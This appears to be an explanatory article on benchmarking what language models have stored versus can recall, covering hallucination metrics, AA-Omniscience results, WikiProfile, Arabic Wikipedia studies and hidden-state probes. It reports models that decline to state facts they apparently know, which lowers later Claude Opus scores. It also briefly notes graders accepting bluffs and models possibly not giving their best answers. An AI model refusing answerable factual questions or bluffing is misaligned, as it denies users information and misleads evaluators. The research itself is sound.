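The scoring of many close cases depends on the grader's instructions. In one example, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns, and the answer is Carl Ginet. If the model's reply is that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks it as not attempted. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to encourage caution, but the score doesn't show that the hedged guess included the right name. A tester studying stored knowledge should count such replies separately.

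Grading instructions can also conflict. The same grader should accept "100.2 million" when the answer is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the answer is 28 million. Such cases barely affect an average over thousands of questions, but they can change a count of confabulations, which is usually much smaller.

Li estimates from a manual check that the grader in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* made mistakes on only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of answers. Other testers can't assume their grader is as accurate, so they should check a sample of answers from each grade by hand. The sample should include answers marked right, because Kalai and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader will sometimes accept a bluff.

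### Four ways to score the same answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. AA-Omniscience uses the first three of these measures:

- **Accuracy** is c / (c + w + p + a), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is 100 × (c − w) / (c + w + p + a). It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.
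- **Hallucination rate** is w / (w + p + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.
- **False abstention** is the share of facts the model can recall on which it nevertheless abstains.

Here is how three imaginary models compare on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | 90 |
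| Wrong | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Abstained | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Net score | 56 | 24 | 82 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 90% | 80% |

A and B have the same accuracy, although B gives nine times as many wrong answers. A scores better on the other two measures.

Model C has the best net score and a hallucination rate almost as bad as B's. The rate is based only on the 10 questions that C didn't get right, and it got 8 of those wrong. C is therefore bad at recognizing when it doesn't know something, but this seldom comes up because it got the other 90 questions right. Across all 100 questions, C gave 8 wrong answers and B gave 36.

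The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If C had correctly answered one of the two questions it abstained on, 8 of its 9 failures would have been wrong answers, and its rate would have risen from 80 to 89 percent. The rate is also hard to compare between models of different ability, because C's 10 failures are probably on harder questions than A's 40. To compare how well two models recognize their limits, the tester should give both the same unknown items.

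If each wrong answer loses k points, A scores 60 − 4k and C scores 90 − 8k, so A overtakes C once the penalty exceeds 7.5 points. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 88 percent. A hospital might reasonably want a higher threshold for drug doses, and would then prefer A.

None of the first three measures shows whether A is too cautious. To find out, the tester can repeat the 36 questions A abstained on and require a guess. Suppose 12 of the guesses are right and the guess floor is 2 percent. Only about one of those 12 is likely to be luck, so A could probably recall about 71 of the 100 facts, including the 60 it answered correctly at first. It abstained on about 11 of those 71, a false abstention rate of about 15 percent.

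Without such a second run, false abstention is very hard to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could state many facts that the later Claude Sonnet 4 declined to state. Li suspects that Claude Sonnet 4 had stored them too, but concedes that the earlier model's answers don't prove this.

Large differences in hallucination rate may reflect how a company trains its models to respond more than what the models know. On Li's three hardest levels, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in at least 98 percent of the cases where it failed to give the right one. The smallest versions of GPT-5 did so in 3 to 4 percent. A model that knows very little can also have a very low rate. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

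### The latest AA-Omniscience results

These are the leaders on version 1.1, which came out in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Opus 5.5: 48 | Claude Fable 5.1: 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort: 68% | Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort: 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort: 66% |
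| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% | Command A+: 14% |

"Effort" is how much thinking the model does. The Claude results include answers that fallback models gave when a safety filter flagged a question. None of the lists includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which are newer.

Fable 5.1's results are similar to Model C's but less extreme. Its accuracy of 68 percent and net score of 46 imply that it gets about 22 percent of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's results are very close to Model A's. Its net score and hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly.

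Gemini 4 Carbon's lead depends on the full one-point penalty. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

On the original version, two new models were more accurate than their predecessors, but only one had a lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions and reached an accuracy of 67.2 percent, up from 65.4 for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports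 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Abstaining more often can't fully explain this improvement, because it would not have raised accuracy.

The leading models now score far higher than those in the first round of tests in 2025, even on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis has removed the easiest questions. In that first round, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, 4.8, and no model answered more than 39 percent of the questions correctly.

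## What the answers can and cannot show about stored knowledge

Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. If the questions are hard to guess, those answers are good evidence that the model has stored the facts. The other 41 percent are much harder to interpret, because the model may have stored many of those facts even though it failed to produce them with this wording and these settings.

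A little arithmetic shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose a model produces a stored fact 65 percent of the time and gets an unstored one right 2 percent of the time. If it has stored a share s of the facts in the test, then

P(stored, given a right answer) = 0.65s / (0.65s + 0.02(1 − s))

P(stored, given a failure) = 0.35s / (0.35s + 0.98(1 − s))

| Share of the facts that the model has stored | Chance that it has stored a fact it got right | Chance that it has stored a fact it failed on |
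|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 4% |
| 50% | 97% | 26% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 87% |

In every row, a right answer is evidence that the model has stored the fact. What a failure means depends almost entirely on s, which is what the tester was trying to find out.

Repeating a question gives only limited evidence about whether the model has stored a fact. Repeated right answers can still come from a default guess, so a low guess floor matters more than a large number of repeats. Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that the fact is missing, because whatever kept the model from producing it the first time will probably do so again. To estimate s, the tester needs a test that can bring out facts that ordinary questions miss.

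### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon and colleagues built such a test, WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They call a missing fact an empty shelf, and a stored fact that the model can't recall a lost key.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions supply the start of the article, cut off before Paterson's name, to check whether the model has encoded the fact. Four more omit the article, two asking for the bassist and two, the reversed questions, asking for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions with four options each.

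The researchers gave the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with thinking on and off, and collected eight answers to each. They then sorted the facts into five profiles for each model.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
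| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent. Without thinking, they still failed to recall 34 and 26 percent of them, respectively. If these figures are right, most of the strongest models' errors on facts like these are failures to recall stored facts, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

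The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in either passage format, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the six tests, 99 percent of the facts would count as encoded and only 66 percent as known, even though the passages were no easier than the questions. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. But GPT-5 failed on about 35 percent of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, and on only 17 percent when just the two direct questions counted, so someone who asks only for the bassist would see about half the gap.

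The choice of denominator also affects what the results show about model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models were better at both storage and recall when recall failures are counted as a share of encoded facts. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent of all facts in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23 percent in the largest, with 27 billion, and recall failures fell from 91 percent of encoded facts to 41 percent. As a share of all facts, recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more without necessarily getting better at recalling it. But the largest model had encoded five times as many facts as the smallest, so it had far more that it could fail to recall.

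### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 85 percent of the popular ones. The gap in recall was about four times as wide as the gap in encoding, and all the strongest models showed the same pattern.

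So when a strong model's accuracy drops on little-known subjects, the drop may mostly reflect poorer recall. This may not hold for much rarer facts, because even the facts from the least-viewed pages in this set come from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Small models also differ, because they had encoded far fewer of the rare facts.

Reversed questions cause failures of a different kind. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 83 percent of the facts it had encoded, but reversed questions for only 74 percent. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. Because the models could recognize the right answers, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

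A simpler explanation is that the model can work backwards from the options. Suppose the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The model can consider who played bass in each band, which requires only the link from band to bassist, the direction used in the original article. Success on multiple-choice questions therefore shows that the model has stored something about the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the bassist to the band.

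Under either explanation, the fact is in the weights, so a wrong answer to a reversed question is especially poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. To find out whether a model has stored a fact, it is better to ask about it in the direction texts usually state it.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

The claim that strong models have stored nearly everything in WikiProfile depends on the passage test. The median passage is about 100 words long, enough that a model might work out the missing words from the context without having stored the fact.

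As precautions, Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off and used passages that never contain the answer. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject any fact whose answer it judged guessable. For instance, they instructed it to reject a passage about the Strait of Hormuz that gives the strait's Persian name just before the missing word "Iran". Only 36 percent of the candidates passed this check and two others.

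But the same instructions allow a passage that leaves out the name of an event and says that the Panathenaic Stadium is in Athens, fell out of use after the fourth century, and was later refurbished and hosted the event's opening and closing ceremonies. The missing event is the first modern Olympics. A model that had stored only where those Olympics took place could probably fill the gap without having stored anything about the stadium. Asking a model whether an answer is hard to guess also can't replace measuring how often other models guess it.

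The formula for correcting a score for guessing shows how much this objection could matter. Gemini 3 Pro passed the passage test on 98.1 percent of the facts and directly recalled 72.2 percent. Suppose that it had really stored only the 72.2 percent and inferred the rest from the passages. The success rate g on unstored facts would then have to satisfy

0.722 = (0.981 − g) / (1 − g)

which gives a g of about 93 percent. For GPT-5, the figure is 88 percent, or 78 percent if only the direct questions count as recall. The smallest Gemma model passed on 14 percent of the facts in total, including any it had stored. Larger models are better at inference, but it is hard to believe that they could complete around nine in ten of these passages without the facts. If they could complete half, Gemini 3 Pro would still have stored about 96 percent of the facts.

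The objection therefore lowers the estimates somewhat but doesn't remove the gap between storage and recall. A tester could measure g directly with passages about events that happened after the model's training ended, since the model can't have stored those facts. These passages should be as long and specific as the originals.

It is also unclear what counts as having a fact. Someone may be able to recite a whole poem but not answer a question about its last line. Similarly, a model may produce a fact only when completing the original article. It has encoded the fact, because the answer comes from its weights, but this may be of little use to anyone who asks a question.

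### Facts from Arabic Wikipedia

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, with one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times. The researchers labelled a fact "known" if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, "weak" if at least 25 percent were, and "unknown" otherwise.

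Between 67 and 93 percent of the facts were classed as unknown, depending on the model and language. Even for the most popular tenth of subjects, the share was at least 58 percent. For 91 to 98 percent of the unknown facts, none of the eight answers was right. The grader probably counted some known facts as unknown, because it looked for matching text and sometimes missed a correct answer. Checks by other models put its error rate between 4.6 and 13.4 percent, which is too low to change the overall result.

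Aijaz and colleagues argue that these facts are "missing knowledge, not failed extraction", mainly because the right answer almost never appeared. But if a model had stored a fact and produced it only 5 percent of the time, it would still have a 66 percent chance of failing eight times in a row. Some stored facts may come out less than 5 percent of the time.

They also found that a simple classifier could tell known facts from unknown ones before a model had written any of its answer. The classifier read the model's *hidden states*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a question. In the three models they tested, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. It could not have relied much on question length or the subject's popularity, since neither alone separated known facts from unknown ones much better than chance.

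However, the classifier was trained on labels from the models' own answers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. A model fails both when a fact is missing and when it is stored but inaccessible, so the classifier's success is compatible with either explanation. Aijaz and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the gap is "real for any practical purpose" either way. That is true for someone who needs an answer from the model as it stands, but a developer choosing between more training data and better recall needs to know which explanation is correct.

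The "shared ignorance" in their title doesn't settle the question either. For two models from different families, 75 to 91 percent of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. The equivalent overlap for known facts was only 16 to 61 percent. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the models' training data have the same gaps. But if two models each failed on a random 85 percent of the facts, their failures would still overlap by 74 percent. On the Arabic questions, the overlap in unknown facts was only 1.1 to 1.6 times the overlap expected by chance, while the overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times. Facts that are hard for one model to recall may also be hard for others, so models could share some failures even if they had all stored every fact.

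### Why the two results differ

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150 from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles | 791,060 about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 5 open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Separate test for storage | Yes, using the original passage | No, only questions without the passage |
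| To count as known | Over half the gradable answers right for each of four questions, two of them reversed | At least three quarters of the answers right for one question |

Both conclusions could be correct for the models and facts they cover. In WikiProfile, small models were often missing facts. Gemma 3 4B failed to encode 57 percent of the facts and had recall failures on 29 percent, while Gemma 3 12B failed to encode 35 percent. Several of Aijaz and colleagues' models are about that size, and text about Arab culture is probably scarcer in their training data, so many of the unknown facts are probably missing from the smaller models. This is less clear for the largest model, gpt-oss-120B.

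A small gain from thinking is weak evidence that a model the size of Gemma 4 12B lacks the facts it fails to recall. When Aijaz and colleagues turned thinking on for that model, the share of known facts rose only from 6.5 to 9.0 percent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 percent in English. Thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than 20 percent of those they had not encoded. But a model of this size may gain little from thinking even when it has stored the facts. The earlier Gemma 3 12B, which reasons only when a prompt asks it to, recovered less than a fifth of the encoded facts that it had failed to recall directly.

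### An experiment that could decide

The most direct experiment would be to run the passage test on the Arabic facts. Aijaz and colleagues have already recorded the sentence in the source article that supports each answer. For each fact that a model never got right, a tester could turn thinking off and give the model the article up to the answer. The same test on articles about events after the model's training would show how often the model can infer the answer from the text.

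Suppose the model completes 60 percent of the passages about its unknown facts and 10 percent of those about later events. Correcting for guessing gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 56 percent, so the model had stored over half of the facts it seemed to lack. If it completes 12 percent of the passages about unknown facts, the estimate is about 2 percent, and nearly all of the facts are either missing or too hard to retrieve even with this test. Running the test on GPT-5 as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the facts.

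A much smaller hint can also help. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only the first token of the answer, such as the first few letters of a name. If the question is who advised Richard Feynman and the tester supplies "Whe", the model may write "Wheeler" just because that is a common way to finish a name. The test therefore also uses wrong beginnings, chosen from the same type of answer, that the model gave the same probability as the right one. If the right beginning works clearly better than the wrong ones, the model has probably stored something about the fact. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) also uses cues to study words that a model can't retrieve, but it leaves out proper names, which are the answers to many factual questions.

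Failure on all of these tests would make it much more likely that the model lacks the fact, but would not prove it. If the training text is public, a thorough search that does not find the fact is stronger evidence. If the search finds the fact, the tester still has to work out whether the model learned it.

### Evidence from inside the model

With open models, researchers can also look for a fact in the network's internal activity. *Inside-Out*, by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, compared what three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could produce with what a classifier could read from their hidden states. The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each.

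They measured knowledge by how well a score ranks the possible answers. For each question,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates include two acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Matching each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to answer "BMW", and ranking the answers by how likely the model was to produce them put the acceptable one first in only three pairs, so K was 3/8. The classifier, which read the model's hidden states after it had processed the question with each proposed answer, ranked all eight pairs correctly, so K was 1.

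The researchers trained the classifier on other questions and took care that it could not learn the test facts. They compared it with three scores based on the model's output, including how likely the model was to reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The classifier beat all three for every model and type of fact. Its average K was 40 percent higher than the best alternative's, with the advantage ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2.

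On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 percent when they counted only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent. This is the best evidence that even 1,000 wrong answers can't show that the model lacks a fact.

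It is still not quite proof that the model had stored those facts. In the Volvo example, one right answer is a word from the question and the other contains that word, so a classifier could favor both without knowing anything about buses. The added answers also came from a database, while the rest came from the model, so the classifier might be responding to some difference other than correctness, such as a more standard form of a name. A useful control would be to add a wrong answer that came from the same database and that the model had also never produced. If the classifier ranked it first nearly as often, the 9 percent would be weak evidence of stored knowledge.

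#### Familiar names

Other internal signals indicate whether a name is familiar. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found features (patterns of internal activity) in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model recognizes, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Changing the strength of these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about a familiar subject or make up details about an unfamiliar one, which shows that the features influence the model's answers.

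*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but has not stored the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave a famous one that he did not write.

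That example shows why a familiarity signal isn't evidence that the model has stored a given fact. Someone who mistakes the signal for knowledge would expect the model to be reliable on the subjects where it is most likely to invent details.

#### What internal readings leave open

*Inside-Out* points out a related problem with classifiers that judge single statements, which may detect the model's uncertainty instead of its knowledge. A model may register that "BMW" is doubtful without having stored the right answer. Ranking all the answers to one question is a stricter test, because general uncertainty about the question doesn't single out the right one.

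A classifier can also find information the model never uses when it answers. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Ferrando and colleagues did with familiarity. If a simple classifier finds no trace of a fact, the model may still have stored it in a form the classifier can't detect.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may often be able to state, in the right context, facts that seem to be visible only inside it. Running the passage test on the 9 percent of questions from *Inside-Out* would be a good way to check this. If the model completed most of those passages correctly, two very different methods would indicate that it had stored the facts.

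### When refusals look like missing knowledge

Even if a model can recall a fact, it may decline to state it. On Li's test, scores rose through successive versions of Claude Opus until version 4.6 and then fell:

| Model, without thinking | Score | Size that the score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

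Li attributes the fall in the last column mainly to refusals, which earn no points and which the later versions give far more often. Li rejects the literal reading, that Anthropic cut the model to less than a fifth of its size in two releases. The wording of the questions may also encourage refusals, because the 345 questions about computer scientists tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person.

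Li also reports that a mild penalty for wrong answers largely reverses the ranking. This fits the explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because a penalty favors any model that declines instead of answering wrongly, whether or not it has stored the facts.

The later versions may also have stored different facts. Li found that on 15 questions about rare facts that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both answered wrongly, the two models never gave the same wrong answer. Models with the same weights usually agree on at least 30 percent of such questions, and at that rate, 15 disagreements in a row would happen only about 0.5 percent of the time. Opus 4.7 therefore probably isn't the same network with more cautious training on top. Anthropic may have retrained it, and the new training may have left out some facts that 4.6 had learned, but these 15 questions can't show whether it did.

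Aijaz and colleagues found that the same model can decline to answer much more often in one language than in another. Llama 3.1 8B replied "I don't know" or something similar at least once in eight tries on 51.5 percent of its unknown facts in Arabic, but on only 5.0 percent of those in English. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figures were 70.1 and 21.4 percent. The researchers counted every such reply as not correct. They checked that these replies almost never contained the right answer, but that check can't detect answers the model could have given and didn't. A boundary measured in Arabic could therefore differ from one measured in English partly because the model guesses more often in English.

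Requiring a guess would help separate caution from missing knowledge here too. If Opus 4.6 and 4.8 score about the same when both must answer, refusals explain the fall. If 4.8 still scores about 12 points lower, it has probably lost facts or become worse at recalling them, and the passage test could help show which. This works only if the models give their best answers, which they may not do even when told to guess.
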